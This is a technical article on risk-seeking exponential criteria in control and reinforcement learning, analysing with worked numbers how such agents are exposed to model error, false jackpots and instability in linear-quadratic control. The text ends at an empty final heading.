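# Risk-Seeking Exponential Control and Its Exposure to Model Error

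## The exponential criterion and the sign of its risk parameter

Risk-sensitive control is the study of agents that compare gambles by something other than their average payoff. An agent choosing among plans with uncertain outcomes needs a rule that reduces each plan's possible outcomes to one number. The usual rule is the expected value. The exponential criterion passes each outcome through an exponential function before averaging, and the sign of a single parameter determines whether rare bad outcomes or rare good ones get extra weight. Most of the literature concerns agents that guard against the bad ones. An agent with the opposite sign, which favors the good ones, might lose more than others when its model of the world is wrong or when it pursues the wrong reward, depending on the setting and how the loss is measured.

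A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent may meet. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of situations, actions and rewards. The *return* R is the sum of those rewards, often with later ones discounted. To compare policies before trying them, the agent needs a *model*, which specifies the payoffs and the probabilities of what follows each action. *Model error* is any difference between the model's probabilities or payoffs and the true ones. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) gives a standard example: an agent learns in simulation to balance a pole of length 0.5, then has to use the same policy to balance poles of lengths from 0.2 to 0.8.

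### The criterion and where it came from

An agent with an exponential criterion chooses the policy that maximises

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

in place of E[R]. The number β is the risk parameter. The logarithm and the division by β undo the exponential, so the result comes out in units of reward. It is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure payoff that the agent values as highly as the gamble. The formula has no value at β = 0, but its limit there is the expected return, and Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, simply write that case in as a separate branch. Near zero,

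(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var[R],

with an error of order β². A positive β therefore adds a bonus for variance and makes the agent risk-seeking; a negative β subtracts a penalty and makes it risk-averse. At the far ends the probabilities drop out altogether. As β goes to plus infinity the certainty equivalent tends to the best payoff that has any positive probability, and as β goes to minus infinity it tends to the worst, a result that *Finding equilibria* (2025) proves in the course of a study of games on graphs.

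Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, applied the criterion to sequential decisions in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. They gave one procedure for finding the policy with the highest certainty equivalent over a finite horizon and another for an infinite horizon. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, used the exponential of a quadratic cost as the objective for a linear system with random disturbances. The best controller was still linear but, unlike the risk-neutral one, depended on the covariance of the noise. Jacobson also found that the controllers matched the solutions of two games, one cooperative and one noncooperative. Chapman and Smith (2021), in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, recount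 that Peter Whittle generalised the theory in the 1980s and 1990s, in particular to systems whose state the controller can only partly observe.

The criterion has lasted partly for computational reasons. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the agent can work backwards from the last step to the first, as it would with an expected return. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, cite results showing that no other non-linear transformation of the return allows this. Discounting complicates the method slightly. Treating the whole discounted return exactly requires a risk parameter that shrinks at every step. Many papers instead hold β fixed and take a new certainty equivalent of the future value at each step. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that the gap between the two versions is of order |β| for small β.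 The step-by-step version always has an optimal policy that does not change with time, while an agent that maximises the whole-return version may want to revise its plan midway.

Adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent, so the agent's starting wealth never changes its choice. But multiplying every payoff by a positive constant changes the agent's attitude to risk unless β is divided by the same constant. For example, an agent with β = 0.14 when payoffs are in dollars needs β = 0.0014 to make the same choices when they are in cents. One therefore cannot judge how risk-seeking an agent is from β without knowing the spread of the rewards.

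### Other signs, same criterion

Authors disagree on which sign of the risk parameter means risk-seeking. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, note the lack of consensus in a footnote and follow the actuarial convention, in which a positive parameter means risk aversion. *Beyond Expectation* (November 2026) uses positive β for risk-seeking, while *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) uses it for risk aversion. Noorani's 2023 dissertation, *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity*, is inconsistent, labeling positive β risk-averse when introducing the criterion and risk-seeking in a theorem three pages later.

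Control theorists add a further twist because they minimise a cost C where others maximise a reward, and some carry a factor of two. Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, use the plainer of the two control forms. In finance, Lleo and Runggaldier (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy–Entropy Duality*, apply the criterion to the logarithm of wealth relative to a benchmark, and there β = 0 gives the Kelly portfolio, the one with the fastest expected growth. Setting R = −C converts the cost formulas:

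| Field and example | Formula | Risk-seeking when | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning: Noorani and colleagues | maximise (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] | β > 0 | none |
| Actuarial form: Mortensen and Talebi | maximise −(1/b) log E[exp(−bR)] | b < 0 | β = −b |
| Control: Kataoka and colleagues | minimise (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] | θ < 0 | β = −θ |
| Control with a factor of two: Chapman and Smith | minimise −(2/θ) log E[exp(−θC/2)] | θ > 0 | β = θ/2 |
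| Finance: Lleo and Runggaldier | maximise −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θR)] | θ < 0 | β = −θ |

### One choice with numbers

Suppose an agent can have a sure payoff of 1, or a ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The ticket's expected payoff is 0.5, so a risk-neutral agent turns it down. An agent with risk parameter β values the ticket at

(1/β) log(0.95 + 0.05 exp(10β)),

and this passes 1 at about β = 0.137. Below that value the agent takes the sure payoff, above it the ticket. At β = 0.14 the ticket's certainty equivalent is 1.015. At β = −0.14 it is 0.27, and at β = 1 it is 7.0, well on the way to the limit of 10.

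The mean–variance formula undervalues the ticket. The ticket's variance is 4.75, so at β = 0.14 the formula gives 0.5 + 0.07 × 4.75, or about 0.83, and an agent that relied on it would keep refusing the ticket until β reached 0.21. About three quarters of the shortfall comes from the ticket's skewness, which the formula omits. For highly skewed gambles such as rare jackpots, "risk-seeking" therefore means much more than a preference for variance.

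The *tilted distribution* is the easiest place to see what drives the agent's choice. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(βR), then rescales the results to add up to one. At β = 0.14, the jackpot's probability is multiplied by exp(1.4), about 4.06, and the blank's by 1. After rescaling, the jackpot has a weight of about 17.6% instead of 5%. At β = −0.14, its weight is 1.3%.

These weights also measure sensitivity to payoff errors, because the derivative of the certainty equivalent with respect to one outcome's payoff is that outcome's tilted probability. If the model slightly misstates the size of the jackpot, the agent with β = 0.14 misjudges the ticket's value by 17.6% of the error, the risk-neutral agent by 5%, and the agent with β = −0.14 by 1.3%. The order reverses for errors in the blank's payoff, which the risk-seeking agent weights at 82% and the risk-averse agent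 at nearly 99%. Changing the sign of β therefore shifts sensitivity from one set of outcomes to another, rather than reducing it for every outcome.

### Chance as helper and chance as opponent

There is a second way to write the criterion, and most arguments about model error start from it. Let P be the distribution of outcomes in the agent's model, let Q be any other distribution over the same outcomes, and let P_β be the tilted distribution. The *relative entropy* KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of log(Q/P), measures how far Q lies from P; it is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Since P_β equals P times exp(βR)/E_P[exp(βR)], substituting it into the definition gives

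KL(Q‖P_β) = KL(Q‖P) − β E_Q[R] + log E_P[exp(βR)].

Divide by β and rearrange:

(1/β) log E_P[exp(βR)] = E_Q[R] − KL(Q‖P)/β + KL(Q‖P_β)/β.

The left side is the criterion, and Q does not appear in it. The last term on the right is zero when Q = P_β. For positive β it is positive at every other Q, so the two terms before it can never add up to more than the criterion, and they reach it at the tilted distribution. For negative β the last term is negative at every other Q, and the inequality turns round. Hence

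- for β > 0, the criterion equals the maximum over Q of E_Q[R] − KL(Q‖P)/β;
- for β < 0, the criterion equals the minimum over Q of E_Q[R] + KL(Q‖P)/|β|.

Noorani and colleagues state both halves. The ticket serves as a check. Under the tilted distribution at β = 0.14, the ticket's mean payoff is 1.76 and the relative entropy is 0.104. The penalty is therefore 0.104/0.14 = 0.74, and subtracting this from the mean payoff gives 1.015, as before.

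A risk-seeking agent plans as if chance were helping it, subject to a penalty on that help, which falls as β grows. A risk-averse agent plans as if against an opponent who can distort the probabilities, subject to a similar penalty. These correspond to Jacobson's cooperative and noncooperative games, respectively. Later fields mostly kept the risk-averse version. Lleo and Runggaldier describe the cautious investor as optimising "under a penalized adverse probability tilt". QuantEcon's economics lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* uses a zero-sum game with a malevolent second agent, and Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, derives a pessimistic choice mechanism for problems with discounting. The risk-averse version is attractive because planning against distorted probabilities gives some protection if the true ones differ from the model. The known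 guarantees under model error build on this protection.

If P gives an outcome probability zero, any Q that gives it a positive probability has infinite relative entropy and so incurs an infinite penalty. Neither the helper nor the opponent can use such a Q. A risk-seeking agent therefore gives no weight to a jackpot that its model rules out, but it can give a large weight to one that the model wrongly allows at a tiny probability.

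### Which tail each sign weights

Noorani and colleagues report a theorem that makes the link between sign and tail exact for long trajectories. It comes from large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how fast rare events become rarer as a process runs on. For a given negative β, the risk-averse case, maximising the criterion amounts to making the probability of a return below a certain threshold decay as fast as possible. For a given positive β, the risk-seeking case, it amounts to making the probability of a return above a certain threshold decay as slowly as possible. In both cases β fixes the threshold, so a user who cares about a particular level of return has to search for the corresponding β.

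Over a finite run, the only guarantee comes from the Chernoff bound, which limits tail probabilities using exponential averages, and what it guarantees depends on the sign of β. For negative β, the bound is P(R ≤ T) ≤ exp(−|β|(J − T)), where J is the criterion's value. Raising J lowers the upper bound on the probability of a poor result, and Marthe and colleagues use this to make the criterion a practical tool for avoiding low returns. For positive β, the inequality becomes P(R ≥ T) ≤ exp(−β(T − J)). Raising J then only raises the upper bound on the probability of a very good result, which doesn't guarantee that such results will occur. At β = 0.14, the upper bound on the probability of the ticket's jackpot is 28%, but the actual probability is still 5%.

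### Three things that can be tilted

In a sequential problem, Q is defined over whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product, over all steps, of the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. If the agent is unsure of its model, there is one more factor, the probability that the model is true. The exponential can tilt any of these factors, with quite different consequences depending on which it tilts.

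*Environment noise* is randomness in the world that the agent does not control. A tilt towards lucky noise is only an assumption the agent makes, and it does not change how wind or dice behave.

The agent's own random choice of action is different because the agent can change how it chooses. If the environment is deterministic, all the randomness in a trajectory comes from the policy, and the agent can adopt the tilted distribution as its behaviour. Noorani writes the duality in this form, with the maximum or minimum taken over policies while the environment stays fixed. For a risk-seeking agent in a noisy environment, this form generally gives too low a value, because the best trajectory distribution needs favourable noise as well as good choices. Control engineers often work with a case in between. Kataoka and colleagues assume that the control input and the noise enter the system through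 the same channels, so that any control amounts to a drift in the noise. Under that assumption, the controller can imitate a helpful shift in the noise, but doing so takes control effort.

*Model uncertainty* is the agent's uncertainty about which model is true. Data can reduce it, but not environment noise. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the two with a double-layered objective, which accounts for both uncertainty about the transition probabilities and chance within a given model. The agent updates its beliefs about the model by Bayes' theorem after each stage, and in the long run they converge to the true transition probabilities of the training environment. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) builds on this convergence with a criterion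 that favours robustness while data are few and exploration later.

An agent that applies one exponential to both outcome noise and model uncertainty loses the distinction between them, and a risk-seeking agent can lose a lot of money as a result. For example, two machines sell the ticket from before. The first is known to pay 10 on 5% of plays, independently each time. The second either pays 10 on every play or never pays, and the agent gives the first possibility a probability of 5%. For a single play the machines are identical, and at β = 0.14 both are worth 1.015. If the agent must instead choose between committing in advance to ten plays and taking a sure total of 10, the expected total from playing is 5 on either machine. At the same β, ten plays on the first machine have a certainty equivalent of 10.2, slightly more than the sure 10. Ten plays on the second have a certainty equivalent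 of 78.6, and the tilted distribution gives the "always pays" hypothesis a weight of more than 99.99%. The values differ because independent noise averages out over repeated plays, while an error in the model recurs on every play and the exponential compounds it.

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) finds a related limitation in a model of exploration. The exploration bonus it derives from an exponential of reward depends on the noise only through the total variance of the prediction. The bonus therefore cannot distinguish uncertainty due to a drifting world from uncertainty due to noisy observations, although the best bonus treats the two differently. In the paper's simulations, an agent using this bonus did substantially worse than one that never explored.

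### Two measures of harm

Suppose an agent follows the policy that its model ranks highest. We can measure the harm from model error in two ways. The *overstatement* is the value the model predicts for this policy minus the value the policy actually obtains. The *loss from error* is the value the agent would have obtained with a correct model minus the value it actually obtains. We can compute either one using the agent's own criterion or the plain expected return, and the two criteria can give opposite answers.

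Suppose the model gives the jackpot a probability of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.04. The agent with β = 0.14 buys the ticket. Its criterion values the ticket at 1.015 under the model and 0.82 under the true probability, an overstatement of 0.19. With a correct model it would have taken the sure 1, so its loss from error is 0.18 by its own criterion and 0.6 by expected return. The agent with β = 1 also buys the ticket, and its overstatement is slightly larger, at 0.22. Its loss from error is zero by either measure, since it would have bought the ticket with a correct model too. Its average return is still 0.6 below the sure payoff, but this shortfall comes from its preference for risk.

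In the reverse error, the jackpot has a true probability of 0.05 but the model assigns it zero. The agent with β = 1 then takes the sure payoff. It loses 6.0 by its own criterion, the largest loss in any of these examples, but gains 0.5 in expected return because the error kept it from taking a gamble with a lower expected return than the sure payoff.

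## One gamble with a false jackpot

When true payoffs are random, an agent's earnings depend on both its risk preference and the errors in its model, and the two effects are hard to separate. They can be separated if every option has a fixed true payoff and chance exists only in the model. Agents then agree on each option's true value whatever their β, and a wrong choice loses the same amount by every criterion.

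### Thresholds for a false jackpot and a false disaster

Suppose a safe option pays 1 and a worthless option pays 0. The model describes the safe option correctly but gives the worthless one a false probability p of paying 10. The agent values the worthless option at (1/β) log(1 − p + p exp(10β)). Setting this equal to 1 gives 1 + p(exp(10β) − 1) = exp(β), so the agent switches to the worthless option once p exceeds

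p = (exp(β) − 1)/(exp(10β) − 1).

The threshold's limit at β = 0 is 10%, so a risk-neutral agent makes the mistake only if the false probability is above that. The threshold falls to 3.5% at β = 0.2 and 0.44% at β = 0.5, and rises to 21% at β = −0.2.

The agent loses 1 by making this mistake, whatever the value of β. A higher β widens the range of model errors that lead to the mistake and increases how much the agent overvalues the worthless option. With p = 5%, the agent values that option at 1.39 when β = 0.2 and at 4.2 when β = 0.5, but gets nothing in either case.

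The size of the imagined prize matters a great deal. For a prize of M, the 10 in the formula becomes M. Raising M from 10 to 100 lowers the risk-neutral threshold from 10% to 1%, but at β = 0.2 the threshold falls from 3.5% to about 5 in ten billion. At β = −0.2 the threshold hardly changes and stays above 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%, however large M is.

Now reverse the error. A good option pays 1, the alternative pays 0, and the model wrongly gives the good option a probability q of losing 10. The agent abandons the good option once q exceeds

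q = (exp(β) − 1)/(exp(β) − exp(−10β)).

| β | False chance of winning 10 that attracts the agent to the worthless option | False chance of losing 10 that drives the agent from the good option |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40% | 0.27% |
| −0.2 | 21% | 2.8% |
| 0 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.44% | 40% |

The columns are nearly mirror images, and would be exact ones if the false disaster left the agent with −9 instead of −10, because both errors would then misstate a payoff by 10. A risk-seeking agent is therefore vulnerable to false jackpots but resistant to false disasters, and the reverse is true of a risk-averse agent. Which agent does worse depends on the errors its model is likely to contain.

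The errors differ in how easy they are to detect. An agent that falls for the false jackpot expects at least 1 and gets 0. An agent that avoids the false disaster expects 0 from the alternative and gets 0, so its overstatement is zero even though it has lost just as much. Comparing predicted with actual returns would therefore reveal only the false jackpot.

### Sensitivity to a small false probability

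The same reasoning works for any gamble. Suppose the model is correct except that it moves a small share ε of the probability to a payoff M. The average of exp(βR) changes from E[exp(βR)] to (1 − ε)E[exp(βR)] + ε exp(βM). Differentiating the certainty equivalent with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

(1/β)(exp(βM)/E[exp(βR)] − 1).

Statisticians call this derivative an influence function. As β goes to zero, it becomes M − E[R]. For positive β, it grows exponentially with M but never falls below −1/β. For negative β, it falls exponentially as M becomes more negative and never rises above 1/|β|.

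For an option with a true payoff of 0 and a false payoff of 10, the derivative is 31.9 at β = 0.2, 10 at β = 0, and 4.3 at β = −0.2. These rates hold only for very small errors, because the certainty equivalent can't exceed M. Once p exp(βM) is large, a risk-seeking agent values the false jackpot at roughly M − log(1/p)/β. At β = 0.2, it values a one-in-a-million chance of 100 at about 31, while a risk-neutral agent values it at 0.0001. Dividing the false probability by ten lowers the risk-seeking agent's value by only 11.5. Making the model more accurate about tiny probabilities is therefore a weak defence against huge false jackpots, and capping the payoffs the model allows would help more.

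Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, derive the same function for a risk-seeking learner, in terms of losses instead of rewards. They use its bounded side to partly explain why training methods that concentrate on low-loss examples cope well with mislabeled data. A mislabeled example produces a very large loss, which in terms of reward is a false disaster. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) gives a related guarantee for risk-seeking learning when the training distribution differs from the true one, with an error term that grows with the distance between the two. Risk-seeking is the robust choice in this literature because the errors appear as large losses, to which a risk-seeking learner gives little weight. *Loss-Based Risk Measures* (2011) proves that the risk-averse version's sensitivity to large losses is unbounded.

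Limited data cause a different kind of error. A sample can miss a rare outcome, but it can't include an impossible one. If a ticket truly wins 5% of the time, 20 observed plays will include no win about 36% of the time, and the agent will then think the ticket worthless. It will miss a 5% disaster just as often. When sampling is the only source of error, a certainty equivalent computed from the sample is on average too low for a risk-seeking agent (positive β) and too high for a risk-averse one (negative β), because the logarithm is concave. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, simulated this for insurers that set premiums from 50 to 500 past losses. The more risk-averse insurers substantially underestimated their risk and charged too little, even with 500 observations.

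### A floor for one sign and a ceiling for the other

The duality with relative entropy yields a guarantee for each sign. Let P be the distribution of returns that the model predicts for the chosen policy, Q the true distribution, and J the criterion's value under P. Since J is a minimum over distributions for negative β and a maximum for positive β, putting Q into the duality gives

- for β < 0, a floor: E_Q[R] ≥ J − KL(Q‖P)/|β|;
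- for β > 0, a ceiling: E_Q[R] ≤ J + KL(Q‖P)/β.

The false jackpot with p = 5% shows how different the floor and the ceiling are in practice. The true payoff is always 0, and the relative entropy is log(1/0.95), or 0.051. At β = −0.2, J is 0.221 and the floor is −0.035, only just below the true payoff. At β = 0.2, J is 1.39 and the ceiling is 1.64. The ceiling is correct, but it doesn't help an agent that will receive nothing, and it would still be correct if the true payoff were −1,000.

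Noorani and colleagues turn both inequalities into statements about probabilities. If returns can't exceed R_max and the relative entropy is at most ε, then for negative β

P(R ≤ ξ) ≤ (R_max − J + ε/|β|)/(R_max − ξ).

They define a robust policy as one with a guaranteed minimum probability of exceeding some return. For positive β, they get only an upper limit on the probability of a high return, as with the Chernoff bound. An upper limit can't show that a policy meets their definition.

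The floor limits the overstatement but not the loss from error. In the false disaster with q = 5% and β = −0.2, the agent abandons the good option for the alternative, which the model describes perfectly. The relative entropy for that choice is zero, the floor is 0, and the agent gets 0. The guarantee holds exactly, but the agent is still 1 worse off than it should be.

A more negative β reduces the penalty term but also reduces J, so choosing β requires a compromise. *Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) proves that the best compromise gives an exact bound. For costs, the highest expected cost over all distributions within a given relative-entropy limit equals the lowest bound obtainable by varying the risk parameter. An engineer who can quantify the possible model error can therefore derive β from it rather than choose it by taste.

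### What the published bounds require

The standard reference for the floor is *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control* (Dupuis, James and Petersen, 2000). It works with costs, and bounds the true system's ordinary expected cost by the model's risk-sensitive cost plus the relative entropy. The bound is informative only if the risk-sensitive cost is finite and the model gives positive probability to everything that can really happen. If the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, the relative entropy is infinite, so the floor covers wrong probabilities but not omitted outcomes. Dupuis and colleagues point out that without this second condition, no such bound can hold for a broad class of cost functions.

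The condition is strict for systems that move continuously under random noise. The true system may differ from the model in its drift, the average direction of its motion, but not in the intensity of its noise. An observer could determine the noise intensity exactly from any stretch of a path, so the relative entropy between two systems with different intensities is infinite, however small the difference. Dupuis and colleagues propose a model in which the intensity jumps at random between two values. This model covers a true system with either intensity, but the bound gains an extra term that grows with time.

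The floor also concerns only the average return. An agent that cares about rare events may want a bound on the exponential criterion itself under the true distribution, and relative entropy is too blunt for that. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, use instead a family of divergences with an order α:

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_Q[(Q/P)^(α−1)].

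As α approaches 1 this becomes the relative entropy, and at higher orders it gives more weight to outcomes that the model makes far too unlikely. Write J_β(P) for the criterion's value under P with risk parameter β. For 0 < b < c and α = c/(c − b), their results become, in terms of reward,

- J_b(Q) ≤ J_c(P) + D_α(Q‖P)/c;
- J_−b(Q) ≥ J_−c(P) − D_α(Q‖P)/c.

So the risk-averse sign again gives a lower bound and the risk-seeking sign an upper bound. Using either bound requires evaluating the policy at a more extreme risk parameter than the one of interest. It also requires the divergence of order α to be finite, which is a stronger condition than finite relative entropy.

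The Rényi bound can be much tighter than the relative-entropy bound. One example is the probability that a random path, with no drift in the model, rises above 4 within one unit of time. Under the model, this probability is 6.3 in 100,000. If the true path might have an upward drift of 0.1, the Rényi bound at its best order is 9.8 in 100,000, and the exact figure is 9.4. The relative-entropy bound for the same drift is about 200 in 100,000.

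Atar and colleagues also have a lower bound that applies to positive β:

J_c(Q) ≥ J_b(P) − D_α(P‖Q)/c.

P and Q are swapped in this bound's divergence, so the divergence is infinite whenever the model gives positive probability to something that can't happen. The bound is therefore useful when the model overestimates the probability of a real jackpot, but it guarantees nothing when the jackpot is false. It is also a lower bound on the risk-seeking criterion, which can be high even when the average return is poor. Kataoka and colleagues use Rényi divergence too, with orders above 1 for risk-averse control and between 0 and 1 for risk-seeking control. But their divergence measures how far the controlled system is from an ideal target, so their equivalence result is not a bound on model error.

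### Choosing among many options

Choosing the option that looks best creates a further overstatement, which affects even a risk-neutral agent with unbiased estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and Ben-Haim (2019) sets out a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher. Its overstatement is therefore at least as large as that of the truly best option, which is zero on average.

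If all the options have the same true value and their estimates have independent, standard normal errors, the expected overstatement is 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. For 100 options it is about 2.5, half of the expected range of 5.015 that *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives for 100 standard normal draws. The agent loses nothing here, since every option is equally good. When the true values differ, the overstatement is smaller, but the agent can lose value by choosing a worse option. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, it fails to pick the best one 27% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected overstatement for this example from 0.22 to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

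These figures scale with the standard deviation of the estimates, which depends on β. By the sensitivity formula, a small error in the probability of winning 10 changes the valuation about 3.2 times as much at β = 0.2 as it does for a risk-neutral agent, and only 0.43 times as much at β = −0.2.

Having more options makes a risk-seeking agent more likely to fall for a false jackpot, but it can make a risk-averse agent less likely to be put off by a false disaster. Suppose an agent with β = 0.2 can choose a safe payoff of 1 or a worthless option, and the model gives each worthless option a false chance of winning 10, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 5%. The agent picks a worthless option 31% of the time when there is one and 97% of the time when there are ten, since a single large enough error will mislead it. A risk-neutral agent never does. Suppose instead that an agent with β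 = −0.2 has good options, each with a false chance of losing 10 drawn in the same way. It wrongly walks away 45% of the time when there is one good option, but only about 3 times in 10,000 when there are ten, because all ten errors have to be large. This protection requires many good options, so adding worthless options to a single good one doesn't help.

The usual remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and shrink it towards a prior expectation. Smith and Winkler show that this removes the overstatement if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that it is often unclear where the prior should come from.

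### Which errors experience corrects

If the agent chooses repeatedly, experience helps correct the risk-seeker's error. An agent that believes in a false jackpot plays for it, gets nothing and lowers its estimate, whereas one that believes in a false disaster stays away and gets no evidence that could correct its belief. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses this asymmetry, known as the hot stove effect, and finds that it persists even when a bad impression reduces sampling without stopping it. One of his learners draws two payoffs from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then ten more if their average is positive but one more if it is negative. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time. Rational Bayesian learners have no bias on average, but with normally distributed payoffs and priors,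 most of them still underestimate the mean payoff.

How long correction takes depends heavily on β. Suppose the agent starts with a 5% estimate for the false jackpot, as if it had seen one win in 20 plays, and updates the estimate after every blank. It judges one play at a time and loses 1 each time it plays. At β = 0.2 it stops after 9 blanks, at β = 0.5 after 208, and at β = 1 after about 12,800. An agent with β = −0.2 and the same 5% estimate for a false disaster never tries the good option, so it loses 1 in every round. After enough rounds, its total loss exceeds even that of the agent with β = 1.

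This advantage disappears if a single trial can do lasting harm, as it might if the supposed jackpot were actually a disaster. It also disappears if the agent doesn't observe its true payoff, as when it learns from a faulty reward signal.

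## Steering a linear system with quadratic cost

Unlike an agent that buys a ticket and has no influence on the draw, a controller acts again after every disturbance, and an error in its model affects every action. The standard problem for studying this is the linear-exponential-quadratic-Gaussian problem, which Jacobson introduced and Whittle developed. It has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines in one dimension.

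### The Riccati equation

Let x be a deviation from a target, such as the difference between a room's temperature and the thermostat setting. At each step the controller observes x and chooses an action u, and the next deviation is

x' = ax + bu + w.

Here a is the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks without control, b is the strength of the actuator, and w is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent across steps. The cost of each step is qx² + ru², and the reward is minus half the cost, so no reward can exceed zero.

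The solution works backwards in time. Suppose that the value of being at x is −½Px² plus a constant, for some positive P. If the controller's action takes the state to m = ax + bu before the noise arrives, the certainty equivalent of the next state's value is

(1/β) log E[exp(−½βP(m + w)²)] = −½Sm² − (1/(2β)) log(1 + βσ²P), where S = 1/(1/P + βσ²).

This is a standard integral, which Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of lecture slides, works out for several dimensions by completing the square. The controller now minimises ru² + S(ax + bu)². Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −Kx, with the *feedback gain*

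K = abS/(r + b²S).

Substituting this back leaves a²x²/(1/S + b²/r), and adding the cost qx² of the current deviation gives the Riccati equation for P:

P = q + a²/(1/P + b²/r + βσ²).

The noise affects the gain only through the product βσ², so doubling the noise variance changes the gain exactly as doubling β would.

### Noise as a second actuator

The term b²/r measures how far the controller can move the state for a given control cost. A risk-seeking controller adds βσ² to this term, as if it could also steer with the noise. The duality with relative entropy explains why. By a lemma that Petersen proves for normal distributions, shifting the noise's mean from zero to v gives a relative entropy of v²/(2σ²). A plan that relies on this shift therefore incurs a penalty of v²/(2βσ²), which equals the cost of producing the shift with a second actuator of strength 1 and cost coefficient 1/(βσ²).

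The controller divides the planned correction between its real actuator and this imaginary one in the ratio b²/r to βσ². If b, r, σ² and β are all 1, the plan assigns half of the correction to noise. Real noise has mean zero, so on average it does not provide that half. For negative β, the imaginary actuator works against the controller, which applies more control to compensate.

Whittle described risk-seeking as optimism and risk-aversion as pessimism. Vitale sets out the pessimistic version, in which the agent considers the *stress*, defined as the cost minus a penalty that grows as the noise becomes less probable. The agent finds the noise that maximises the stress and chooses the action that minimises it against that noise. Whittle also allowed the risk-seeking case, in which the penalty is added to the cost and the agent chooses its action as if the noise also minimised the total.

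Pessimism of this kind makes an agent bolder. In Vitale's examples, a risk-averse central bank reacts more strongly to inflation than a risk-neutral one, and a risk-averse monopolist produces more. Optimism has the opposite effect. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* uses this difference to test people's attitudes to risk as they steer a ball. When the noise increases, risk-averse people should push harder from the same position, risk-seeking people should push less hard, and risk-neutral people should push just as hard as before.

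Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, calls risk-seeking control "more aggressive" and suggests that it may perform better on average. In the one-dimensional problem, however, it acts more weakly. It can perform better on average than a risk-averse controller but, if the model is correct, it cannot outperform the risk-neutral controller, which maximises average performance by definition.

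### An unstable system

Take a = 1.2, so that a deviation left alone grows by 20% a step, and set b = q = r = σ² = 1. The Riccati equation becomes P = 1 + 1.44/(1/P + 1 + β), which rearranges to

(1 + β)P² − (1.44 + β)P − 1 = 0.

At β = 1 this is 2P² − 2.44P − 1 = 0, whose positive root is P = (2.44 + √13.95)/4 = 1.544. Then S = 1/(1/1.544 + 1) = 0.607, and K = 1.2 × 0.607/1.607 = 0.453. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

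| β | P | S | Gain K | Factor a − K with a correct model | Stable while the true a is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.26 | 7.02 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 2.05 |
| 0 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.02 | 1.18 |

The last column follows because the controller multiplies each deviation by the true a minus K. Deviations die out if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the true a must be below 1 + K. A risk-seeking controller has a smaller K and therefore a smaller margin if the system is more unstable than modeled.

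In the bottom row the limit is below 1.2, so the controller fails even though its model is correct. The lowest gain that stabilises the system is 0.2, which requires S = 0.2 and so 1/P + β = 5. The Riccati equation then gives P = 1 + 1.44/6 = 1.24, so deviations grow when β exceeds 5 − 1/1.24 = 4.19.

At β = 5, deviations grow by 2.4% a step and double about every 29 steps, and the expected cost per step rises without limit. Yet by its own criterion, this controller scores −0.195 per step, which is better than the −0.223 scored by the risk-neutral gain of 0.79. The criterion is dominated by trajectories in which the noise holds the state near zero, and in those trajectories a small gain saves control effort. This failure occurs only when the system is unstable without control. If a is between −1 and 1, the optimal controller always shrinks deviations at least as fast as no control would,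 so no β makes a correctly modelled system unstable.

### The loss from an underestimated a

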